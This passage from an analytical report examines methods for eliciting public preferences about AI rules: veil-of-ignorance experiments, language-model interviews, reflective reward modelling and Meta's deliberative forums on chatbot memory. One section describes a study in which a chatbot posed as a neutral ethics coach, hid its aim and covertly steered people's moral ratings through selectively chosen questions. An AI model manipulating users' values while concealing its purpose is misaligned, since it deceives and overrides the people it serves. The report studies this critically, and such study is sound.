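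Concern for fairness also doesn't explain two of the results well. In Study 4, people knew that the other players were bots, which gain nothing from a fair share, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst off. In Study 5, people behind the veil talked about fairness more than the control group did, but they were not significantly more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. But both studies were small, and in Study 4, mentions of fairness predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did. Concern for fairness probably played a part, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of the effect came from people avoiding risk.

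### When people learn their position

After the harvest, the researchers assigned each person a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some people had benefited from their first choice and would now lose by repeating it. In Study 2, the veil made these people more likely to stand by a choice to help the worst off, but not a choice of the larger total. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off and moved to a dense field, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the larger total and moved to a sparse field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs.

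Some of this durability may come from who made the choice. In the control group, some people with sparse fields chose to help the worst off only because they would benefit, and they had reason to switch later. Nobody behind the veil could choose on that basis, so a larger share of the people who made the same choice probably believed in it. Their choices would last longer even if the veil had changed nobody's values.

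A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole gap. Suppose believers always keep their choice and self-interested people always switch. Believers then make up 30% of the people in the control group's sparse fields who chose to help the worst off, and so at most 30% of everyone. If believers make up 66% of the people who made that choice behind the veil, then at most 45% of people there could have made it (0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45), but Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority did.

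The stakes were low because the second round was hypothetical and the harvest bonus in Study 1 was at most £1.50. The AI assistant did little more than hand out trees, and a human helper might have prompted the same choices. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), two of the researchers call the work a proof of concept with participants from the United Kingdom and say that rules for AI still need a democratically legitimate process.

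### The veil and self-driving cars

Self-interest is a larger obstacle when a person could die because of the rule. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approve of self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and would like others to buy them, but would themselves rather have cars that protect their passengers.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the veil as a preliminary exercise in seven experiments with 6,261 people. In the car dilemma, a car can save nine pedestrians by swerving, but this would kill its one passenger. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which gave them a 90% chance of surviving if the law made the car swerve and a 10% chance if it didn't. They then answered a policy question without the veil. Those who had done the exercise were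 more likely to favour the rule that saved the most lives. The same happened with a medical dilemma and with a real donation to one of two charities.

What people choose behind a veil depends heavily on the options they have, so this result doesn't contradict the harvesting game, where the veil made people willing to give up part of the total. Somebody dies whichever way the car goes, so maximin doesn't favour either rule, while swerving clearly gives the better average outcome. In the harvesting game, maximin and maximising the average conflicted.

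Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that the design of Huang and colleagues' exercise favored swerving. Its instructions told people to respond "from a purely self-interested perspective", and anyone with a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian has a selfish reason to want the car to swerve. In an alternative version, people had an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, which gave them a 50% chance of survival under either rule. They were still more willing to sacrifice the passenger than people who saw only the passenger's side. Even odds remove the selfish reason to swerve, but they also give the single passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, which is an odd kind of impartiality.

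Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, reasoning about probabilities and perspective-taking alone can't explain the effects they found. People also gave their final answers after the exercise, when they were free to ignore it. Some may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, but they still accepted it as an answer to a moral question.

A third option can separate Rawls's prediction from Harsanyi's. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, had 239 Italians choose among three rules for a car with one passenger and three pedestrians in its way. Participants saw each person's chance of survival under each rule. At first they didn't know which chance belonged to which role. Then they saw the roles but not their own, and finally they learned whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian.

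| Rule for the car | Average chance of survival | Lowest chance | Chosen with all roles hidden | Chosen with only own role hidden | Chosen by passengers | Chosen by pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 50% | 1% | 4% | 6% | 28% | 5% |
| Save the most people | 74.5% | 1% | 64% | 52% | 28% | 72% |
| Protect the worst off | 52% | 38% | 33% | 42% | 44% | 23% |

Behind both veils, most people chose the higher average, in line with Harsanyi's view. Once they knew their roles, many passengers abandoned that rule because it would almost certainly kill them. In a second study, 76 people saw the stages in varying order, and behind either veil about half or slightly more chose to protect the worst off. So the veil didn't reliably lead people to one principle, and the order of the questions may have mattered as much as how much information people had.

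### Does a veil reveal what people think?

A veil of ignorance is designed to stop people from favoring their own position, so an impartial answer is partly a product of the procedure and not simply an opinion the person already held. A passenger who wants her own car to protect her has a real preference, and a developer who reports only what she chose behind the veil leaves it out.

There is more than one impartial answer. Someone can also be impartial by deciding for a group she doesn't belong to, as a social planner would. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of earlier experiments, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report that people's preferences in that position differ from those behind a veil. They also found that people care a great deal about where differences in income come from. The harvesting game assigned fields by chance, so nobody had earned a dense one. Participants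 might have been less willing to help the worst off if the difference had come from harder work.

Attitudes to risk can also shape the answer people reach behind the veil. *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) derives extra concern for the worse off from a principle about how to take risks when one could be anybody. Critics may reasonably ask why a person's caution about her own prospects should decide how an AI system treats other people.

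Defenders reply that the veil doesn't have to measure existing opinion, because its purpose is impartiality. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, by Greene, Huang and Bazerman, presents it as a tool for making decisions more impartial. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which policy for allocating hospital ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic they would want if they didn't know whether they were young or old. Older participants had opposed giving priority to younger patients, and the exercise reversed their opposition.

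The reply is persuasive when a rule will bind everyone and people disagree because of their positions. It doesn't justify using the veil for a setting that each user can choose for herself, because there her own position is what should count. It is also weaker when people disagree about values, since someone who thinks secret memory is wrong in itself will think so whoever she turns out to be.

For the memory rule, a researcher would have to decide which positions participants might occupy. For example, one user saves a few minutes because the chatbot remembers her illness, and another has a secret exposed on a shared computer. If participants see only these two positions, maximin favours requiring notice, assuming that notice would have prevented the exposure. Which rule gives the better average outcome depends on how many users there are of each kind and on how many saved minutes make up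 for one exposed secret. The researcher can supply the number of users, but participants have to weigh the minutes against the secret by imagining lives unlike their own.

Evidence about AI in welfare offices suggests that people are bad at judging what others in a different position would want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people chose between waiting longer for a human official, for example eight weeks, and getting a faster decision from an AI system that wrongly rejected more claims. When participants who weren't on benefits tried to answer as recipients would, they overestimated recipients' willingness to trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. A developer could reduce this error by first asking people who share computers how an exposed secret would harm them, and then showing their answers to everyone who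 has to choose from behind the veil.

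## Reflection in conversation with a language model

A conversation with a language model can raise objections to people's answers that they would not think of on their own. Suppose someone says that a chatbot should be allowed to use old conversations without telling users, because this saves them from repeating themselves. The model can ask whether she would say the same about a family that shares one computer, and then follow up on her reply. But the model chooses which cases to bring up, so her final answer may reflect its questions more than her own thinking.

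### Letting the model ask the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. In some interviews GPT-4 made up cases for people to judge. In others it asked yes-or-no or open questions. A comparison group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of being interviewed.

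GPT-4 then read the conversation or the paragraph and estimated how likely the person was to say yes to each test case. Yes-or-no interviews gave better predictions than paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference on the question about bread could be due to chance because it had too few participants. The other two interview styles had mixed results. People generally found interviews no more demanding than writing.

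The paragraphs covered their writers' preferences less well than the writers first thought. People rated this coverage on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the test cases, and the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for paragraphs about articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for those about stealing bread. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu. A rule for chatbot memory could miss some of its writer's preferences in the same way.

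Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. They compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and saw no shift. But the check was rough. It compared about 90 people with 30 on the bread questions, so a difference of up to 20 percentage points on any single question could have been chance. It would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. And the comparison group had just spent several minutes describing their views, so their answers weren't snap judgments either.

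### From a conversation to a personal reward model

Blair and colleagues went further and designed the conversation to make people reflect. In their main study, participants watched a simple computer game in which four characters each owned an orchard containing apples and garbage, and decided whether the blue character behaved respectfully. The procedure had five steps.

1. The system sorts a large pool of recorded games into groups and shows the person a typical game from each, so that she sees varied behaviour. She explains in one to three sentences whether the character acts respectfully.
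2. A language model reads her explanations, guesses what she bases them on and suggests other things to consider. It might guess that she wants the character to stay in its own orchard, and suggest that picking up garbage could matter too.
3. She replies to the guess and the suggestions. If her view has changed, she can go back and explain the first games again.
4. The model predicts her verdict on more games, and the system asks her about the one where the prediction is least certain. Uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities. If the model gives "respectful" 55% and "disrespectful" 45%, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.
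5. The conversation now serves as a written account of what she means by respect. To judge a new game, a language model reads the whole conversation and a text version of the game, and answers "respectful" or "disrespectful".

This produces a reward model for one person, based on her explanations instead of thousands of strangers' choices. Twenty-one people used the system to define respect, and nine others used it for dilemmas about self-driving cars. Their conversations averaged 16 and 18 minutes, respectively. Everyone then labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers tested the models' predictions on 20 of them.

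| Study | People | Reflective dialogue | Explanations without reflection | Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 21 | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Self-driving cars | 9 | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two verdicts, so guessing scores 50% even if one verdict is much more common. The advantage of the reflective dialogue is about two more correct predictions out of 20.

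Personal models made the most sense for respect, because people meant different things by it. The researchers counted 12 considerations in the conversations, such as whether the character took other people's apples, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing (48%). People agreed more about the cars, and a network trained on 30 labels predicted a person's choices in that task better than the dialogue did.

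### Did reflection cause the improvement?

Everyone in the table's comparison used the reflective system, according to Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a longer version of the paper. To imitate a system without reflection, the researchers used the same conversations but removed everything after the initial explanations. The reflective model therefore had more information about each person. Plain follow-up questions, with no guesses or suggestions, might have helped just as much.

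A bigger problem is that participants label the test scenarios after talking with the model. Suppose a participant doesn't care about garbage until the model suggests it, then decides that respectful characters pick it up and labels the scenarios accordingly. Her later replies will predict those labels much better than her first explanations will, so the reflective system will score higher because it changed her mind. The score would be the same whether she had discovered something she cared about or simply taken up the model's suggestion.

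In interviews afterwards, at least five of the 21 participants said that the model's guesses and suggestions had led them to rethink or narrow their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues think people were refining their views. That may be right, but the study's design can't rule out that the model steered them. In the car study, only one of the nine participants went back to revise the first explanations, yet accuracy still rose. The researchers take this to mean that reflection helps people communicate views they already hold, but having more text to read could explain the rise equally well.

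A better test would randomly assign people to the reflective dialogue or to an equally long set of plain questions, and have both groups label scenarios before and after. Researchers could then measure how much each conversation changed people's labels and how well it predicted them.

### Steering by asking questions

Telling people what they seem to care about may influence them even if the guess is wrong. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people a random statement about their values and presented it as an AI system's assessment. Participants then chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy than about the number of dependent children chose the patient with more years to live 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people told nothing. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.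 Telling people that they cared more about dependent children had no clear effect.

In another experiment, people received the assessment after they had already made ten choices, and it didn't influence them. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people had already settled on a rule. If so, an interviewer should let people explain their own view before it offers a guess, as Blair and colleagues' system does. Explaining their view first may protect people less on an unfamiliar question such as chatbot memory.

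A chatbot that tries to change people's minds can have a much larger effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs.

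The average ratings of the 26 people who had conversations of every kind and came back two weeks later were:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Towards a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral subject | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to hide its aim. It worked mainly through questions and comparisons. It brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role to encourage a stricter verdict, and motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone to encourage a more lenient one. Each question was fair on its own, so a reader who checked them one by one might not notice that the chatbot was steering people by choosing which ones to ask. An interviewer could do the same with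 the memory rule by asking only about patients who are tired of repeating their history, or only about secrets exposed on a shared computer.

### How large and how lasting was the effect?

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.735 for leniency and 1.576 for strictness just after the conversations, and larger ones two weeks later. These numbers appear to be the standard deviations of the changes. An effect size of this kind (Cohen's d) should be the average change divided by that standard deviation, and the published significance levels fit only if the reported numbers are the divisors. The effect sizes would then be

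stricter: 1.25 / 1.576 ≈ 0.79
more lenient: 0.39 / 0.735 ≈ 0.54

Two weeks later, the effects would be about 0.65 and 0.51. These are still substantial for five minutes of conversation, but they don't support the claim that the effect grew stronger.

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings that are extreme partly by chance tend to move toward the middle anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings of the acts that people hadn't discussed. Those ratings hadn't moved just after the conversations, so chance can't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell too, while those of discussed acts stayed about the same. Some of the change that remained after two weeks may therefore have happened without the conversations.

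No participant discussed an act with a chatbot that had no aim, either. Perhaps five minutes of thinking about any act makes people's verdicts less extreme, whoever asks the questions. This would also lower high ratings and raise low ones, and a comparison with cats and dogs can't rule it out.

The researchers infer that participants didn't notice the manipulation only from the fact that they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But participants could have noticed the pressure and not minded it. A direct question at the end, such as whether the chatbot had seemed to favour one side, would have been more informative.

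People may also adopt a chatbot's view without weighing its reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants AI-written advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. On a 100-point scale, answers were about 13 points closer to the selfish option after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The effect was about the same whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT or a philosopher.

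In a second experiment, 490 people first asked the adviser some questions of their own, and it answered either sensibly or absurdly. It told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. Participants who had seen absurd answers rated the adviser far lower, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much as it influenced the others. A third experiment varied the reasons given for a recommendation. Good reasons made it no more persuasive than giving none, and patently bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept each piece of advice if it looks good enough. This is a problem for a developer who wants considered judgments, because an interviewer could give good reasons and get the desired answer even though the reasons made no difference.

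### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Most chatbots have no instructions to change anyone's moral views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined how six ordinary models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, affect people's opinions. Its standard was deliberative polls, which measure opinions before and after a structured discussion. It used 65 proposals from four American polls, and 36 of these came from Meta's forum on chatbots, including all three versions of the memory rule.

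The 4,088 American participants each rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of the models and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed that topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers gave the models almost no instructions except to keep their own names secret, but encouraged participants to use the conversation to explore their views.

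Ratings of the chatbot proposals changed by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and ratings of the political ones by 0.94. These figures ignore direction, so they include people's ordinary wavering. To find the models' influence, Hewitt and colleagues averaged the changes for each proposal and compared them with the changes in the polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too, whether they concerned chatbots (p = 0.01) or politics (p = 0.02). The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel, but that group was a third as large, so its averages were noisier.

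Discussion in the polls brought people's views closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After people talked to a chatbot, the gap between the parties hadn't narrowed and their views were slightly further apart, though the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which someone from the opposing party is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

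### Why the same direction is not enough

Hewitt and colleagues regard agreement with the polls as initial evidence that a model's influence is desirable, but they acknowledge that the models may influence people in quite different ways. That possibility seriously weakens the evidence. A chatbot instructed to turn people against secret memory, and never to mention an argument for it, would move opinion in the same direction as Meta's forum did. It would therefore do well on this comparison, even though the people who talked to it had not heard both sides.

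A deliberative poll gets its authority from its procedure. Participants hear and can question experts who disagree, and they know the organisers want both sides heard. A private conversation with a language model lacks those safeguards, even if it leads to the same opinion. The polls are imperfect too, since somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials.

The overall agreement with the polls is a tendency across dozens of proposals, so the models could also have moved people the wrong way on the memory rule. Hewitt and colleagues point out that such exceptions deserve particular attention if they favour the company that built the model. A company that uses its own chatbot to interview users about memory has a stake in their answers. Using several companies' models may not solve the problem, because the six models had very similar effects on opinion and could share the same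 slant.

### Checks that separate reflection from persuasion

The most direct check is to use interviewers with opposite leanings. A developer could ask people to rate how acceptable secret memory is, from 1 to 7, and then randomly assign them to one of four conversations. Random assignment avoids the difficulty in Teng and colleagues' experiment, where the first rating determined the direction. Invented results might look like this:

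| Conversation | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Travel | −0.1 |
| Interviewer with no instruction to lean | −0.6 |
| Interviewer who leans towards allowing secret memory | +0.1 |
| Interviewer who leans towards requiring notice | −1.1 |

The average change with the two leaning interviewers, compared with the travel group, estimates what talking about the subject does whichever way the interviewer leans. Half the gap between them estimates the steering:

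shared change = (0.1 − 1.1) / 2 − (−0.1) = −0.4
steering = (0.1 + 1.1) / 2 = 0.6

Here discussion makes people less willing to accept secret memory, but the interviewer's leaning matters more. The calculation assumes that the two interviewers push equally hard, so the supposedly neutral interviewer's result should be near the middle, as it is here. If that result were −1.1, the developer would have reason to suspect that the interviewer leaned towards notice. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 140 people per group would be enough to detect a half-point difference between any two groups.

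Telling a model to be neutral is not enough to make its questions neutral, as the "neutral" coach in Hong Kong shows. The developer could write a balanced list of cases in advance, have the model ask about all of them in random order and forbid it to suggest an answer. People who don't know how the participants voted could then read the conversations and count the considerations the model raised on each side.

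In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, tested a chatbot instructed to help people reflect and not to give them answers. Among people who judged the switch version of the trolley dilemma before the footbridge version, those who had used this chatbot gave more similar verdicts on the two, perhaps because it made them compare the cases. But only 65% of the people assigned to it finished the survey, compared with 94% of those with no chatbot. People who dropped out differed from those who stayed, so the more consistent answers may partly reflect who was patient enough to finish. The reflective chatbot also did less than direct advice to correct the sunk cost fallacy, the common error of letting money already spent affect a decision. This gives developers little reason to expect large effects from neutral questions.

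A delayed retest can reveal changes that don't last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), for example, reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. But a change that lasts may still result from persuasion.

The developer can also tell people afterwards what happened and ask whether they still endorse their new answer. Someone whose interviewer favored notice would learn this, see her ratings from before and after, and say which the developer should use. Chan and colleagues told participants that the assessments were random only after they had made all their choices. A warning at the start is no substitute for this step. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the participants knew about the bias.

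People's reactions to being told about the trick can also mislead. Some will defend the new answer because it is now theirs, much as Wu's participants defended replies they had never chosen. Others may reject it out of annoyance, even if the interviewer made a good point. The developer can reduce both problems by also showing people the arguments their interviewer left out, before asking which answer they want to keep.

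## Group deliberation about how AI should behave

People who discuss chatbot memory in a group hear cases from the other members' lives, rather than cases selected by a language model. But groups can also lead people to poor conclusions, because confident members may dominate and the rest may agree just to fit in.

Meta has sponsored a series of large forums on rules for AI. The October 2023 forum provides the most direct evidence so far on whether information and discussion change the rules people want chatbots to follow.

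### How a deliberative poll works

The forums use deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to estimate what a population would think if it had time to study and discuss an issue. Participants answer the same survey before and after a discussion, and a control group answers it both times without taking part in the discussion.

For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov first surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third said they were interested in a series of online discussions. Of these people, the organisers invited 3,974 to the forum and put 1,502 in the control group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the assignment as random. 1,545 people took part in the forum, and 1,108 controls completed the second survey. YouGov then weighted the answers to match each country's population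 on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. Participants then met over video in small groups, typically of 5 to 12 people. Software moderated the discussion by giving each speaker up to 45 seconds, prompting people who hadn't spoken and stepping in when someone was rude. A group could vote to move on to the next proposal. At the end of a session, each group drafted and ranked questions for the panel of experts. Participants attended up to four sessions over the weekend before answering the second survey. The controls received no briefing.

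### Secret memory before and after the weekend

Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Chang and colleagues report these averages for the loosest memory rule, under which a chatbot should use past conversations even if the user is not informed:

| Country | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
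| Brazil | 5.08, 4.02 | 5.75, 5.85 | −1.148 |
| Germany | 4.14, 3.23 | 4.43, 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04, 4.34 | 5.07, 4.85 | −0.491 |
| United States | 5.11, 4.15 | 5.14, 4.77 | −0.595 |

Accounting for the controls' answers substantially reduces the estimated effect of discussion. American participants lowered their average rating by almost a full point, but American controls, who had discussed nothing, lowered theirs by more than a third as much. In Germany, the controls' average changed about half as much as the participants'. The first survey may have started the controls thinking about secret memory, or they may have read about AI between the two surveys.

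The weekend also changed which side was larger. Beforehand, 43.7% of the American participants favoured the loosest rule, which allowed secret memory, and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, having heard arguments against it, 34.0% favoured it and 51.8% opposed it. Opinion in Spain reversed in the same way. Some of the new opposition probably came from people who had started without a view, since the share of Americans answering "do not know" fell from 10.4% to 3.9%.

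Ratings moved the other way for the strictest version, which requires that users know about the memory and can see and delete their history. The next table gives the difference-in-differences for this rule and several others. A dagger (†) marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.895† | 0.00 |
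| The same, if the user can also see and delete them | 0.567† | 0.33 | 0.987† | 0.513† |
| Use online activity to personalise replies | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| The same, with the user's permission | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Use conversational tactics to draw out a user's deepest feelings, if the user is informed | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.12 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

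After the weekend, participants distinguished more sharply between the versions of the memory rule. American participants rated the strictest version 1.87 points above the loosest before the weekend and 3.35 points above it afterwards, while the controls' gap grew only from 2.35 to 2.73. A single question about memory would not have measured most of this change.

Support for some other proposals followed the same pattern. In Spain, the forum raised support for making chatbots as human-like as possible if users are informed (0.696), but not if they aren't (−0.23). Brazilian participants turned against letting people use a chatbot's help in their relationships without telling the other person (−0.729), but their support for the version that requires telling them barely changed (0.02).

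However, some participants moved toward less frequent disclosure when asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. The share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every reply fell from 33.6% to 19%, while more people chose a periodic reminder or a single notice at registration. Perhaps they had considered how repetitive a reminder with every reply would be.

### What hardly moved

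Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. They found 30 significant differences: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 1.8 per country, or about seven overall.

The forum therefore changed some opinions, but the American total is weak evidence on its own. If the 36 comparisons were independent, four or more would be statistically significant by chance about 10% of the time. The same people answered every question, so the comparisons are not independent, and four or more false positives are even more likely.

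The memory results are more convincing than the count suggests. In all four countries, ratings of the loosest version fell and ratings of the strictest version rose relative to the controls. Four of the 144 results also passed a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), where about 0.14 would be expected by chance. Three of these concern past conversations, and the fourth is German support for drawing information from the user's national organisations.

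The forum may also have had smaller effects, since differences of less than about half a point mostly did not reach the threshold. But on most proposals, a developer would have learned roughly the same thing from the first survey, at far lower cost. Chang and colleagues emphasise that unchanged opinions also count as considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the opposing arguments.

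Ratings of secret memory changed a lot while ratings of the use of online activity didn't change, even though both proposals let a chatbot draw on personal data. The wording may explain the difference. The memory proposal stated that the user might not be informed, whereas the proposal on online activity left out whether the user would know. Discussion may have made people more alert to secrecy without changing how they felt about personal data in general.

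### Later forums

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an October 2024 forum in which 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The control group had 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The 19 proposals on the agenda again included memory. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants preferred rules under which users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than memory that is on by default or needs only one request for consent.

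The organisers word the main finding differently. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants support memory "especially if" there are transparency and user controls, while in Meta's summary they support it "as long as" these are in place. A developer could expect some support for memory without these safeguards from Stanford's wording, but none from Meta's.

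Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. The poll included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. By the formula for statistical power, the national comparison of final answers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations. The Colorado comparison could reliably detect only effects at least twice that size, which is larger than most effects of reflection.

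A month later, six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) took part in a joint forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents adapted to their culture, but preferred agents to ask about it rather than infer it from their location or language. Neither summary gives ratings from before the discussion, so these findings don't show whether the forum changed participants' views. The lab has announced a larger industry forum for 2026.

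Meta also held a forum on AI glasses in November 2025, with 550 people in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's June 2026 report gives before-and-after figures for the 319 American participants. One proposal would let the glasses continuously process the wearer's surroundings and automatically select what to record. Opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, while support fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%. The share of people who were undecided or in the middle fell by almost as much as opposition rose. The average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.4, which could be misread as a sign that the discussion had converted supporters.

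Participants' ratings of the conditional option, glasses that choose what to capture but ask permission first, barely changed, from 5.57 before the weekend to 5.61 after it. Ratings of full control by the wearer rose more, from 7.95 to 8.59. Perhaps participants thought that being interrupted for permission all day was a poor compromise.

Discussion also made people more willing to accept rules made by others. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide how people use AI glasses on their premises rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and support for no rules in public places fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. In public places, Americans still preferred to let individuals decide for themselves, while Indian participants leaned slightly towards government rules, according to the lab's announcement, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

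The report on AI glasses lists only the participants' changes, although a control group also answered both surveys. In 2023, changes in the American control group accounted for over a third of the apparent change on secret memory, so correcting for the control group would probably shrink some of the later shifts too.

### The people who didn't attend

Of the people invited to the 2023 forum, 38.9% took part, while 73.8% of the control group completed the second survey. Such unequal dropout can make the groups differ despite random assignment, because giving up a weekend takes more free time and more interest in AI than filling in a second survey.

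The first survey, taken before the forum, is a partial check on whether participants and controls were comparable. The two groups differed significantly on one of 36 proposals in the United States, two in Spain, and three in Brazil. Chance alone would produce about two per country. In Germany they differed on 13, so the German comparison is the least trustworthy of the four.

One German result shows the problem. Average support for secretly using a chatbot's help in relationships fell slightly among forum participants, from 3.16 to 3.04. It fell more among the controls, who had started higher, from 3.88 to 3.31. Because of that larger drop, the difference-in-differences suggests that the forum increased support (0.451, significant).

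In Brazil, the groups also differed at the start on secret memory, with participants 0.67 points below the controls. If chance explained part of this gap, it should have narrowed in the second survey. Instead it widened to 1.83 points, which makes a real effect more likely. However, the Brazilians who attended may already have been turning against secret memory.

Those who stayed away gave similar first answers to participants, but they might have reacted differently to the discussion. If it would not have changed the absent Americans' views at all, the effect on all the Americans invited would have been only about 0.406 × −0.595 ≈ −0.24 points. That assumption is pessimistic, but nobody can test it because the organisers sent the second survey only to invited people who had attended.

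Interest, as well as attendance, affected who took part. Two thirds of the people YouGov surveyed had no interest in taking part, and the final participants were about 9% of the original sample. Chang and colleagues say their weighted results generalise to each country's population. Weighting can correct for having too few young people or too many graduates, but not for having too many people who enjoy discussing technology.

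### The sponsor and the briefing

Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine such exercises commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A sponsor can influence the result by influencing the questions, even without tampering with the answers. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum and lists agenda setting as the first step in its process.

Meta has a commercial interest in what its chatbots remember. In October 2025, it announced that people's conversations with its AI would help determine which posts and ads they see (Meta, 2025). Someone who chats about hiking might then get ads for hiking boots. The forum's proposals described using past conversations as a way "to offer the best user experience", and none of the 36 proposals in the comparison mentions advertising. Participants who approved of chatbots remembering conversations if users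 are notified may have been picturing a helpful assistant, so their answers are poor evidence of whether they would approve of also using that memory for advertising.

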